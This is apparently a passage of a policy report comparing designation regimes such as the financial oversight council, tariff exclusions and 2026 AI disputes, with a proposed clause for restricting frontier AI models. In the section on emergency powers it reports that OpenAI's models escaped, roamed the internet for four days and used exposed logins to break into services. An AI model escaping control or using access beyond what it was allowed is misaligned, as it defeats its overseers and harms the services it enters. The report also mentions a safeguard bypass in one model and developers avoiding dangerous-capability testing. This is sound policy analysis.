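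The council says the guidance does not bind it. But after *MetLife*, ignoring a published method when designating a particular company would be risky. The council can still change the method openly for all companies. Since 2019, a council rule has required public comment before each change, which gives companies some warning and slows the swings in method but has not prevented them.

These rewrites have probably mattered less than the changes in the council's membership. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, while the 2012 guidance was still in force, and it has designated no firms under any later version.

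### An almost unused power

There is no public record of the oversight council starting to consider any company for designation since 2014. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (July 2026) found that the committee responsible for designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The oversight council explained that the committee had nothing to do because no company had been selected. The audit noted that two other committees met regularly and were monitoring the risks. Member agencies' answers to a questionnaire also supported the view that the oversight council could do its job without the designations committee meeting.

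Critics think the council has made the power too hard to use. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), written with two other advocacy groups, argues that the new proposal would make it harder to designate companies that endanger the financial system. According to Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026), the groups are especially concerned about insurers, nonbank mortgage lenders, and private equity and credit firms. The council concedes that trying other measures first and weighing costs may delay its response to a threat.

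The council's main reply is that designation can be unfair, because designating one company but not a similar competitor may shift prices and market shares for reasons unrelated to efficiency or quality. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the council should focus on risky practices across markets "rather than single out individual firms", according to Dallas Express' *FSOC unanimously approves proposed guidance easing pressure on nonbank financial companies*. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, complained that the council had "too often" made arbitrary designations (quoted by Mondo Visione).

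The fairness argument has some force, because three of the four designated companies were insurers and none was a securities firm, although securities firms had been central to the crisis. The two largest surviving investment banks had become bank holding companies in 2008, so the asset threshold already covered them. But regulating activities is fairer only if regulators adopt the rules, and the Congressional Research Service found that they had adopted almost none since 2019. The council can only recommend such rules, and in 15 years it has used its formal power to do so once, for money market funds in 2012.

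Strict procedure does not fully explain why the council stopped designating firms. It started no new cases in the five years before the stricter 2019 guidance, and announced none after the Biden-era council loosened the guidance in 2023. The Congressional Research Service suggests two other causes. The council had designated so few companies, only four, that each could complain that its rivals had not been designated. The Fed also proposed stricter rules for the four but never finalized any, so nobody could point to a benefit.

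The council has had much less trouble designating the systems that settle payments and trades. It designated eight in 2012, and all eight remain designated. They kept their existing regulators, had to follow risk-management rules similar to their old ones, and gained access to the Fed's emergency lending. Unlike MetLife, they cannot go to court if their appeal to the council fails. Companies seem to fight designation mainly when it brings a new regulator and unknown costs.

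### What carries over to AI

An agency that designates AI developers could directly copy the practice of giving written reasons, and it should publish its method before it considers any company. Alder could then hold the agency to that method, as MetLife did. A new administration will probably rewrite the method if it is only guidance, but a method written into statute may not cover the next dangerous ability. As a compromise, the agency could be allowed to change its method after public comment but required to finish any review already under way using the old one, so that officials could not adjust the criteria to fit a company they had already picked.

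The duties that come with designation should also be written before the first firm is designated. MetLife was designated before its rules had been written, which made the costs impossible to estimate and the designation easy to challenge.

GE Capital's release supports telling a company at the outset what would end its designation. An AI developer would find it harder than a lender to meet such conditions, because it cannot sell off a model's hacking ability the way GE Capital sold loans. It can tighten security, vet customers or withdraw the model, so an agency should write down conditions like these. Yearly reconsideration would be too slow, because a leading model can fall behind within months. A review every quarter, or whenever a rival releases a model of similar ability, would be better.

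Of the council's features, group decision-making would have changed the events of June 2026 the most. Commerce sent Anthropic the export-control letter without an interagency review. Under a rule like the council's, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to persuade the heads of several other agencies. Members who disagreed could also have published their reasons, which would have given the company and a judge an informed objection to use. Group decision-making would have helped less against the Pentagon's label, since the president had already announced the punishment.

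The council's timetable is too slow for frontier AI models. Its final vote on MetLife came 17 months after its notice to the company. At that pace, a review of Claude Fable 5 that began on the day of the June letter would end in November 2027. By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to public release in 13 days. An insurer's balance sheet changes slowly, and the council wanted to supervise MetLife before a crisis that might be years away, whereas an AI developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon and nobody can recall them.

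The full procedure could still work for designating companies, because they last longer than their models. Officials could take a year to decide whether Alder should have auditors and security duties, and use a separate, short-lived order if one of its models turned out to be dangerous in the meantime. Dodd-Frank similarly lets the council designate a company before any hearing in an emergency, but the council still needs the same two-thirds vote, must notify the company within 24 hours and must offer it a hearing afterwards. The council has never used this power, so nobody knows whether ten regulators could agree that fast.

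## Exclusions from United States import tariffs

The oversight council designated only four financial companies, too few to test statistically whether it favored some firms over others. Tariff exclusions allow such a test. In 2018 the Trump administration put tariffs on steel, aluminum and a large share of Chinese goods, then let companies apply for exemptions, called exclusions. Two agencies received about 159,000 applications, decided many of them under loose criteria, and posted the applications and results online, so researchers could check whether a company's politics had affected its chances. Politics seems to have affected decisions on Chinese goods, but the same researchers found no effect for steel and aluminum.

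### Two exclusion programs

The Commerce Department ran the steel and aluminum program under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. The U.S. Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, ran the China program under Section 301 of a 1974 law on unfair foreign trade practices. Two Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits, *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020) and *U.S.-China Trade* (2021), describe the programs.

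| | Steel and aluminum (Commerce) | Chinese goods (Trade Representative) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies that use the metal in business in the United States | Importers, industry associations and other American stakeholders |
| Main criteria | Whether American producers can supply enough of the product, of satisfactory quality, within eight weeks | Whether the product is available only from China, whether the tariff would do severe economic harm, whether the product matters to China's industrial plans |
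| Role of rivals | Metal producers could object | Anyone could comment for 14 days |
| Who benefited | Only the applicant, usually for a year | Any importer of the product |
| Applications | About 106,000 | About 53,000 |
| Result | About two-thirds of accepted applications approved | 87 percent denied |

The Trade Representative's criteria left officials more discretion. They told GAO that no single factor was essential, so they could exclude a product that was available elsewhere if the harm from the tariff was severe enough. Contractors made the first recommendation, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each application. The Trade Representative received a single memo requesting approval of 4,416 denials. The agency sent rejected applicants a letter giving the main reason, but it gave no reason when it granted an exclusion.

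Commerce had tighter criteria, but it gave rivals a great deal of influence. It denied 82 percent of the steel applications that drew an objection and 14 percent of the others. Five companies filed about half of all the steel objections. Commerce did not verify objectors' claims about what they could make, nor did it treat the eight-week limit as firm. GAO found 222 denials in which every objector had said it would need longer. Commerce said it also considered how long the import would take to arrive, which is sensible if the foreign supplier was slower still.

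The China program stopped taking applications in January 2020 and finished deciding them that August. Most of the exclusions it extended expired at the end of that year. In September 2018, Commerce began letting applicants reply to objections, and in June 2019 it moved the process to a new website. It added general exclusions in December 2020, so importers of certain products no longer had to apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions of the Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariff Exclusions Process* (2023) proposed further changes. President Trump ended new applications in February 2025.

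### Donations and the China tariffs

The main evidence of favoritism comes from Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*. They analyzed the 7,015 applications to the China program that came from publicly traded companies and had complete data. The agency approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6 percent. The researchers measured how much each company's political action committee (a fund that collects money from employees and gives it to candidates) donated in the 2016 election cycle. Those donations came well before the tariffs, so companies could hardly have made them to buy exclusions.

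A probit regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, estimated how donations changed the chance of approval, adjusting for the company's size, profitability and industry, the type of product and the agency's criteria. Donations and lobbying were measured relative to the company's assets.

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans, who held the White House | +3.94 percentage points |
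| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 percentage points |
| Lobbying spending | +2.15 percentage points |

For a company with $10 billion in assets, one standard deviation in political contributions is about $60,000 to Republicans or $17,500 to Democrats. Either amount changed the chance of approval, which averaged 14.6 percent, by roughly a quarter of that average. Judging by share price movements, an approval was worth about $51 million to the median company.

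The result for donations to Democrats matters most for selective enforcement. Lobbying might legitimately help an applicant by giving officials better information. But a donation to the other party is unlikely to make an application less informative, so Fotak and colleagues infer that officials punished opponents as well as rewarding supporters.

The donation results held up when the researchers left out companies in solidly Republican states and then the industries that give Republicans the most. They also held up when the researchers adjusted for jobs, exposure to political risk and differences between states, and when they looked separately at cases where companies had applied for the same product codes and received different answers. The lobbying result lost statistical significance once they adjusted for state. Companies that hired lobbyists with ties to the administration did better,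 but donors to Trump's inauguration did not.

The findings still warrant caution because the 7,015 applications came from only about 360 companies, averaging about 19 each, and donations vary only between companies. The paper also contradicts itself about Made in China 2025, the Chinese industrial plan. It estimates that products on the plan's list were 67 percentage points less likely to be approved and says the agency "virtually never approved" them. But in its summary figures, 62 percent of approved applications were for listed products, which implies an approval rate of about 23 percent for listed products and 9 percent for the rest. The donation estimates barely change when the list is left out of the regression, so the error probably does not explain them.

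The study also does not show how a donation could have influenced the decision. A contractor with 15 minutes had little reason to look up a company's donations. One possible route is the agency's general counsel, who could overrule the contractors without recording why. Another is Congress, where members of both parties lobbied for particular companies. If officials listened more to Republican members, and those members helped their donors, the same pattern could appear without any official consulting donation records. That would still be favoritism, but a ban on consulting those records would not stop it.

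The data cover one administration. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers said they were then obtaining data on the relatively few exclusions handled under President Biden.

### Studies that found less

As a check, Fotak and colleagues ran a similar test on 14,671 steel and aluminum applications, of which Commerce had approved almost 89 percent. They found that the number of objections and the availability of American substitutes affected approval, but they detected no effect from donations or lobbying. They had expected this because Commerce's program was more transparent and an inspector general was monitoring it.

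Oversight may have helped, but there are other explanations. Commerce approved most applications that drew no objection, which left officials little room for bias. Its criteria were also narrower. The test covered only the applicants' donations, so it could not detect favoritism toward the steelmakers that objected. An exclusion from Commerce was worth more to a company than one in the China program, because its competitors did not share it. If officials give favors where they are most valuable, the bias should have appeared at Commerce.

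Research on other decisions is mixed too. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013), in *Protection for Free*, studied bills in Congress from 1999 to 2006 that would suspend tariffs. Lobbying spending by supporters made a suspension more likely, and spending by opponents made it less likely. Opposition from American competitors reduced the chances even when those competitors spent nothing on lobbying. These bills needed unanimous consent, so either party could block a blatant favor to the other's donors. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) found that donations had little effect on how legislators voted.

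A 2014 study by Maria Correia found that the Securities and Exchange Commission was less likely to take enforcement action against politically connected companies, and that they paid lower penalties when it did. But nobody has a list of the violations the commission ignored, so the study can't rule out that connected companies break fewer rules. The tariff data are better in this respect because they include refused applicants as well as successful ones.

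### What the auditors found

Even if donations did not affect Commerce's decisions, the department did not have the records to show that the process was fair. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) examined more than 100 meetings and calls between officials and interested companies, none of which had an official record of what they discussed. Officials also reconsidered several approved exclusions at an objector's request, although the rules allowed no appeals. The inspector general found no evidence that they reversed any. In another case, officials changed an internal criterion within days of hearing from an objector, and there was no sign that applicants knew about the exchange.

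The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021) reviewed 115 exclusion applications that had drawn objections. In 47, Commerce's evaluators recommended denial even though the objector had omitted required information or answered incompletely. In 67, they did not document why they thought American supply was sufficient. One applicant said it paid more than $40 million in tariffs on tinplate (the steel used for food cans) while it was still testing whether the objector's product was good enough. Commerce also changed decisions already posted online without disclosing it, and anyone with access to the underlying spreadsheet could have altered it undetected.

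Commerce objected that the cases were old and that auditors had hand-picked 15 of them. The hand-picking matters little, because the other 100 were chosen at random and had slightly more problems. Commerce also said that it had no legal duty to record how staff recommendations changed before a senior official decided. It may be right about the law, but improper influence would be easiest to hide in changes made at that stage.

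At the Trade Representative's office, GAO reviewed 16 randomly chosen files, too few to represent the whole program. The general counsel's comment box was empty in every exclusion file, including one where the general counsel had overruled a recommendation to deny. Officials said they checked that each company's applications were treated consistently, but in two of the 11 relevant files the check came after the general counsel had made a recommendation. The agency had no written procedures for deciding which exclusions to extend.

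The agencies later made some fixes. In November 2019, a month after the inspector general's alert, Commerce told BIS staff to record and publish any communication with a company about the merits of an application. In December 2020 it clarified that the eight-week test required an objector to deliver within eight weeks or, failing that, sooner than the foreign supplier could. A year later, GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2021) found that Commerce had not updated its public guidance since June 2019. According to GAO, the Trade Representative wrote down its procedures in February 2022, about 18 months after deciding the last application.

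### Why the same statistics would fail for AI

Researchers could look for bias in the China program because it published thousands of yes-or-no decisions, several companies often sought exclusions for similar products, and donation records were public. Publishing the decisions did not prevent the bias, and the study appeared in a journal more than four years after the last decision.

The number of decisions matters most. Suppose ordinary applicants have a 14.6 percent chance of approval and favored ones 18.5 percent, about the gap in the study. By the usual conventions (an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm), the number of applications needed from each group is

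7.84 × (0.146 × 0.854 + 0.185 × 0.815) / 0.039² ≈ 1,400.

Suppose the five to ten American frontier developers are equally dangerous and an official restricts only those that have criticized the government. An honest official who chose for reasons unrelated to criticism could produce the same result by chance, with these probabilities:

| Number of developers | One critic, and only it is restricted | Two critics, and only they are restricted |
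|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 17% | 7% |
| 8 | 13% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |

With only one critic, even complete bias would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Real developers are also never equally dangerous, so it is hard to find the comparators a court would want.

Waiting for more decisions takes too long. Suppose six developers each release four models a year, and officials delay 20 percent of releases by most developers but 40 percent of those by Alder, the critic. A researcher would need about 53 releases from Alder, or 13 years of data, to detect the difference reliably. By then the officials would probably have left, and Alder might have gone out of business.

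For AI, the protection has to be in place before the decision, and any evidence of bias will have to come from the file on a single case. The inspector general found the changed criterion at Commerce from the dates of a message and of the change, without using statistics. An agency could log outside contacts about a model before restricting it, and record why a senior official overruled the technical staff. The Trade Representative explained why it denied tariff exclusions but not why it granted them, so an agency should keep the same records when it decides not to restrict a model.

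BIS, which handled the steel applications, also sent Anthropic the export-control letter in June 2026. BIS's 2019 policy on recording contacts applied only to tariff exclusions. A similar policy for AI models would have to cover other departments, because Amazon's findings about Fable reportedly went to the Treasury secretary.

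## How the rule designs and safeguards compare

Only the tariff programs produced enough decisions for statistical analysis. For the other eight cases, the best available method is to ask the same six questions about each and look for patterns.

### The nine cases side by side

| Case | Advance notice | Who decides | Criteria and reasons | While the dispute lasts | Burden and speed | Substitute power |
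|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon label | A three-day ultimatum | War secretary, after the president's announcement | Vague statutes, reasons came out in court | Blocked in California 17 days after suit, in force throughout in Washington | On the government in California, deference in Washington, about six months each | A second statute |
| Export-control letter | None | Commerce secretary | Broad regulation, secret reasons | Models off for 18 days | No ruling | The letter itself stood in for licensing |
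| Classified test | None, secret score | NSA director on paper, White House offices in practice | Secret | Developer holds the model back | No appeal | Export-control letter |
| State laws | Yes | Legislature sets the line, attorney general sues | Public numbers, secret incident reports | Model stays on sale | On the state, in court | Federal officials who receive state reports |
| EU AI Act | Yes above 10^25 operations, uncertain below | European Commission | Public but unranked criteria, reasons to the developer | Designation stays in force | On the developer above the line, about eight months in a similar case | Emergency removal from the market |
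| Bills in Congress (FRONTIER Act) | Mostly | Commerce secretary | Written findings | Model off for up to 45 days without ordinary court review | On the government, 30 days for a hearing decision | Barred on one ground only |
| Broadcast licenses | Yes | FCC chairman and staff | Undefined "public interest" | Stations stay on air, mergers wait | On ABC, 99 days to an injunction | Merger reviews, investigations |
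| Financial designation | Partial | Ten regulators by two-thirds vote | Published guidance, long written reasons | Designation stays in force | On the company, 14 months for MetLife | None known |
| Tariff exclusions | Yes | Agency staff | Public results, few reasons for approvals | Importer pays the tariff | On the applicant | None known |

In most of these cases, the company suffered its losses before a final decision. Anthropic's models went offline, OpenAI held back a launch, and ABC kept candidates off *The View*. So the rules for the period before a decision mattered more than the rules about the outcome.

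Under pressure, Anthropic (over the June letter), OpenAI (over GPT-5.6) and Skydance (over its merger) bargained with officials instead of suing. Each time, officials obtained something that no rule required and that did not bind the company's competitors. The companies that won in court (Anthropic in California, MetLife and, provisionally, ABC) relied mostly on what officials had written or said. These wins are only partly encouraging, because a more careful official would leave less evidence.

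The cases differ most in whether the failure was too much action or too little. The AI cases of 2026 mainly involve officials who did too much to one developer. The financial council, by contrast, stopped designating anyone, and the state compute thresholds miss some of the best models. State laws and the EU's designation power appear free of abuse partly because officials have barely used them. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law.

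The nine cases also provide much more evidence about hostile officials than about developers who hide a dangerous model. Politico's reporting, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), found no sign that any of the summer's AI incidents had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

### Two opposite tests

A good rule design has to handle two cases. In one, an official wants to hurt Alder, the outspoken developer, and will use any method that looks lawful. In the other, Birch knows that its new model can break into power grids and wants to keep selling it.

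| Design | Hostile official against Alder | Evasive Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | Passes. He can choose only whom to investigate | Fails. Birch can distill, split the work or train more efficiently |
| Evaluation trigger | Fails if he can choose the test or pass mark after seeing the scores | Passes only if testing is compulsory and someone else checks it |
| Presumption plus designation | Partly passes. He must cite a listed criterion but can pick which one | Partly passes. It reaches small models, but officials depend on what Birch reports |
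| Licensing | Fails. He can simply leave the application undecided | Passes for releases, because Birch must first show that the model is safe |
| Emergency order | Fails until a court steps in | Passes if officials hear of the danger in time |
| Court order | Passes. A judge sees the evidence first | Fails if Birch holds the evidence or the danger is hours away |

The evaluation trigger gives Birch a reason not to test for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring it under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such incentives perverse, and especially harmful while the public relies on developers for most of its knowledge about AI risks. Basing the duty to test on something else, such as spending, fixes this because Birch must then test whatever it expects to find.

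Licensing performs less well against Birch than the table implies, because a release license does nothing about a model that Birch uses only internally. Dean Ball, the paper's first author, said in an interview (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*) that he expects the most consequential decisions will increasingly be made before any public release, as companies use their own models to build better ones. A license to train would cover those models, but it would also give the hostile official an earlier and less visible chance to stall.

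Neither an emergency order nor a court order can recall a model once Birch has published its weights, so Maldonado (2026) proposes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that any testing of open models take place before publication.

The court-order design also depends on who examines the model. Anthropic's October draft would let evaluators work without a license, and Birch would hire the cheapest one. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said auditors would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

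Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) had suggested a better answer, in which agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment is one of the few safeguards that pass both tests, because Birch cannot choose a lenient evaluator and the official cannot choose a harsh one for Alder.

No single design in the table passes both tests. Licensing makes the developer wait for proof of safety, while court orders make the government wait for proof of danger. It makes sense to use different designs for different jobs. A numerical threshold that anyone can check should determine who must test and report, short emergency orders should deal with sudden danger, and a judge should decide on any longer order.

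### Ranking the safeguards

The safeguards below are in order of how strongly the nine cases support them. This ranking is a judgment, since most of the evidence comes from a few disputes.

| Rank | Safeguard | What the cases show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written reasons | They helped decide Anthropic's California case and MetLife's. Without them nobody can judge the June letter | Some delay, and secrets need a classified annex |
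| 2 | Published criteria | MetLife held the council to its own method. Signs of political bias appeared in the looser tariff program | Coverage, because officials may miss an unlisted danger and developers can train to the test |
| 3 | Fast review | Anthropic's early injunction limited its losses. ABC's came after the election | Judges must rule on thinner evidence |
| 4 | Burden on the government | It probably mattered in Anthropic's two cases, though MetLife won without it | Coverage, because a dangerous model stays on sale when proof is thin |
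| 5 | Automatic expiry | None of the restrictions on a named company had a fixed end, which added to the pressure | Officials must repeat their work, and a danger may outlast the order |
| 6 | Recorded contacts | Dates exposed a changed tariff criterion | A little time, and less candid advice |
| 7 | Prospective change | Public comment slowed the financial council's swings in method but did not stop them | Speed, because a new danger waits for a new rule |
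| 8 | Group decision | Ten regulators gave MetLife full reasons, and have designated nobody since | Speed, 17 months in MetLife's case |
| 9 | Exclusive-means clause | No case tests one, though officials changed powers in several | Coverage, because it can block legitimate controls |

Requiring officials to give reasons ranks above setting criteria because the reasons helped Anthropic even under a loosely worded statute. Judge Lin could compare Michael's memo with the Pentagon's conduct, and she found that the conduct undermined the memo. Reasons are a weaker safeguard against an official who drafts carefully. Recording contacts is therefore worthwhile despite its modest rank, since a log of who called whom and when is hard to revise afterwards.

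Automatic expiry would probably rank higher if anyone had tried it on a frontier model. If an official does nothing, automatic expiry lets Alder's model return to the market, whereas a licensing law would keep it off.

Group decision-making has the most uneven record. The financial council's votes made it hard to act on a personal grudge, but having several members did little to restrain the FCC's chairman, because staff acted without a vote. For a short-term order, requiring a second department's signature would keep part of the benefit of a group vote and take hours instead of months.

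The exclusive-means clause ranks last only because it is untested. It would rank near the top if the ranking were based on need, because Anthropic defeated one Pentagon label but remained excluded under the other.

### How much discretion to accept

Some people would keep the power very narrow. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) wants Congress to set clear parameters that apply only to significant risks. He notes that an administration now needs only a legal tool, such as the supply-chain label or export controls, to retaliate against an AI company. In October he added that the government's power to sanction these companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression. Adam Thierer goes further, and Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that he favors "permissionless innovation", with government limited to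 enforcing existing laws and helping the industry write voluntary standards.

Anthropic's October draft also belongs near the narrow end, and the company has an obvious commercial interest in narrow rules. Its position seems to have narrowed since June. One option in the June framework would have let an agency act, through the courts if necessary, whenever an evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The October draft requires the risk to be imminent.

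Others accept a strong power if procedure limits it. The Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary ability to restrict models. The safeguards would be mandatory disclosure, access to courts and perhaps a congressional override, and they would apply whatever legal authority the president used. The think tank is open to giving any president this power even though it is a severe critic of the current administration.

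Maldonado would make officials escalate in steps. They would tell the developer about the flaw in confidence, give it a fixed time to patch, and tighten access only if the patch failed. Maldonado's best evidence is that Mythos came back under tiered access, which shows that a narrower option existed. Maldonado also warns that if cooperation leads to a recall, companies will cooperate less, and the next laboratory to find a hole in its own safeguards may keep quiet.

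A third group worries that tight limits would leave a real emergency unanswered. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) bases its argument on the escape of OpenAI's models, which roamed the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four services. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, made the general point that "We can't run AI safety on the honor system", as quoted by CFO Dive. None of the three has an evident commercial stake.

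This group gained support in November. California published recommendations that include a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and three House members outlined a SAFE AI Act with authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the summaries of both proposals don't specify what evidence would meet these standards. An official hostile to Alder would welcome that vagueness. The same article describes an updated FRONTIER Act with penalties for near misses and guaranteed access for the outside verifiers. These changes would help against Birch without giving anyone a new power to stop Alder.

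The emergency argument is right about speed, but the OpenAI incident supports it less well than it seems to. A shutdown power is useful only once someone outside the company knows there is something to shut down. If OpenAI's models ran unchecked for four days, better monitoring and faster reporting would have helped sooner than a stronger shutdown power.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies, which would avoid much of the argument about models. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Approving products one at a time makes more sense for drugs, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through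 something its maker does after it ships.

This approach covers dangers that no rule about a single model would catch, such as a company letting a rival state steal an algorithmic secret, failing to notice a saboteur on its staff, or running hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. Spending also changes more slowly than models do, so legislators would have to revise the threshold less often.

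Company-based coverage does about as well as a compute threshold on the hostile-official test and better on the Birch test, because Birch cannot escape it by training more efficiently. But a legislator can set the spending threshold to target one of five to ten firms, and a low-spending laboratory with a dangerous model falls below it. Company-based coverage also doesn't settle what officials should do on the day a model turns out to be dangerous.

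Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team. The paper came out a year earlier, and its trigger would surely cover OpenAI, so there is no simple conflict of interest. Still, a company that releases models every few months has reason to prefer oversight of its procedures to approval of each product. Ball also fears that government could monopolize frontier AI, which he says he would criticize "regardless of who the president was". According to Khan (2026), OpenAI's June blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, which would suit a company that already has to follow some of them.

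### A sample trigger and order clause

The narrow and emergency camps disagree mostly about how long a government can wait for proof before acting. An order that is issued on limited evidence, lasts a very short time, and is then reviewed by a judge gives each side much of what it needs. The clause below is one way to write this rule.

1. *Coverage.* A company must test its models for the harms in paragraph 2, and report the results, if it and its affiliates spent more than $1 billion on AI development last year or plan to this year. The agency may change this figure only by a public rule that takes effect at least 180 days later.
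2. *Trigger.* The secretary may restrict a general-purpose AI model, whoever made it, only after finding in writing that it poses a serious risk, even with its current safeguards. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
3. *Like cases.* The finding must list every other model that the agency knows to pose a similar risk. The secretary must restrict those models too, or explain the difference.
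4. *Notice.* The secretary must give the developer the finding and the evidence, and 24 hours to fix the problem. If waiting would be dangerous, the finding must explain why. The developer's cleared lawyers may see classified evidence.
5. *Order.* The order may restrict no more than the risk requires, and must state what would end it. It lapses after 72 hours unless the government has asked a federal judge to extend it. The judge must rule within seven days, and the government must prove the finding. Each extension lasts at most 30 days. The secretary may not issue a second order on the same facts.
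6. *Record.* Within 30 days the agency must publish the finding, without its secrets, and a list of outsiders who contacted officials about the model. It must also publish each warning from an evaluator on which the secretary took no action.
7. *Other powers.* No federal official may use another law to restrict a model because of what it can do, except through a public rule on exporting weights. An official who uses any other power to restrict a named AI developer must give it written reasons within three days.

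Most of these provisions are borrowed. The spending line comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan, and the harm figures come from the state laws. The provisional order that ends unless a court upholds it comes from Anthropic's June framework, as does the rule that agencies hold equally capable models to the same standards. Anthropic would benefit from that rule, as would every rival. The time allowed to patch follows Maldonado. The last paragraph extends the FRONTIER Act's exclusive-means clause, using the Center for American Progress's idea of limits that apply whichever authority officials use.

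An official with a grudge could still time an order for Alder's launch day. If the model earns $20 million a day, 72 hours would cost Alder $60 million, and the full ten days before a ruling would cost $200 million. Both are much less than the $900 million Alder could lose during a 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act.

### The clause applied to June 2026

According to the podcast's summary, Ball said the June controls came with about 90 minutes' notice. Under the clause, Anthropic would have received the evidence in writing on Friday, June 12, and had until Saturday evening to patch Fable or show that the flaws were as minor as it claimed. If Commerce thought waiting was too dangerous, it would have had to explain why in writing.

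The clause could have helped or hurt Anthropic, depending on the government's evidence. An order issued on Saturday evening would have lapsed on Tuesday, June 16, unless government lawyers had gone to court by then. If they had, a judge would have ruled by June 23, a week before Commerce actually lifted the controls. If officials had only the verbal evidence that Anthropic described, the order would probably have ended on June 16. If they could prove that the bypass allowed Mythos-level hacking, the judge could have kept Fable restricted until July 23, about three weeks longer than it was.

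The requirement to treat like cases alike would have made the most difference. Commerce would have had to either restrict GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws, or explain why Fable was worse. A good explanation may exist, but Commerce has never given one publicly.

Commerce would have needed a separate finding to restrict Mythos, because the reported bypass concerned Fable. Mythos's vetted partners would probably have kept access, as would Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the company could identify. Commerce could not have required promises about future models before lifting the order, because such promises would not fix the flaw in Fable.

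The clause would also have burdened the government, whose lawyers would have had three days, one of them a Sunday, to prepare a case about a technical flaw that few people understood. A weaker agency might fail to make its case in time, and restrictions on a model that really was dangerous would then lapse. Longer initial orders would reduce this risk but make a malicious order more harmful, and 72 hours is a guess at the right balance.

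### What officials could still do

Neither this clause nor the FRONTIER Act's would block the Pentagon's label, because the label rests on distrust of the supplier, not on a claim about what its model can do. Paragraph 7 would have required written reasons within three days, but the Pentagon had already written some. To constrain such labels, Congress would have to amend the supply-chain statute, for example by limiting "manipulate" to conduct that involves deception.

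The clause would not stop officials from asking companies to delay releases. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, describes the June testing framework as "voluntary" review backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Paragraph 7 would remove that threat, so OpenAI could have refused the GPT-5.6 request with less to fear from Commerce, but it would still have risked losing government contracts. Requiring officials to publish every request to delay a release, after a short interval, would at least let competitors and judges see which companies they ask.

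Officials could also compel a developer instead of restricting it. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February, and Ball concedes that the government could in principle use that law to commandeer computing power. He thinks it unlikely because the state and the laboratories depend on each other, though that dependence did not prevent the label.

Investigations are the hardest substitute to limit. An agency that sends Alder 600 questions has restricted nothing, so paragraph 7 would not apply, and outsiders may be unable to tell the inquiry from an honest one. Alder's main protection is still a First Amendment claim, for which it must show that its speech was a motive.
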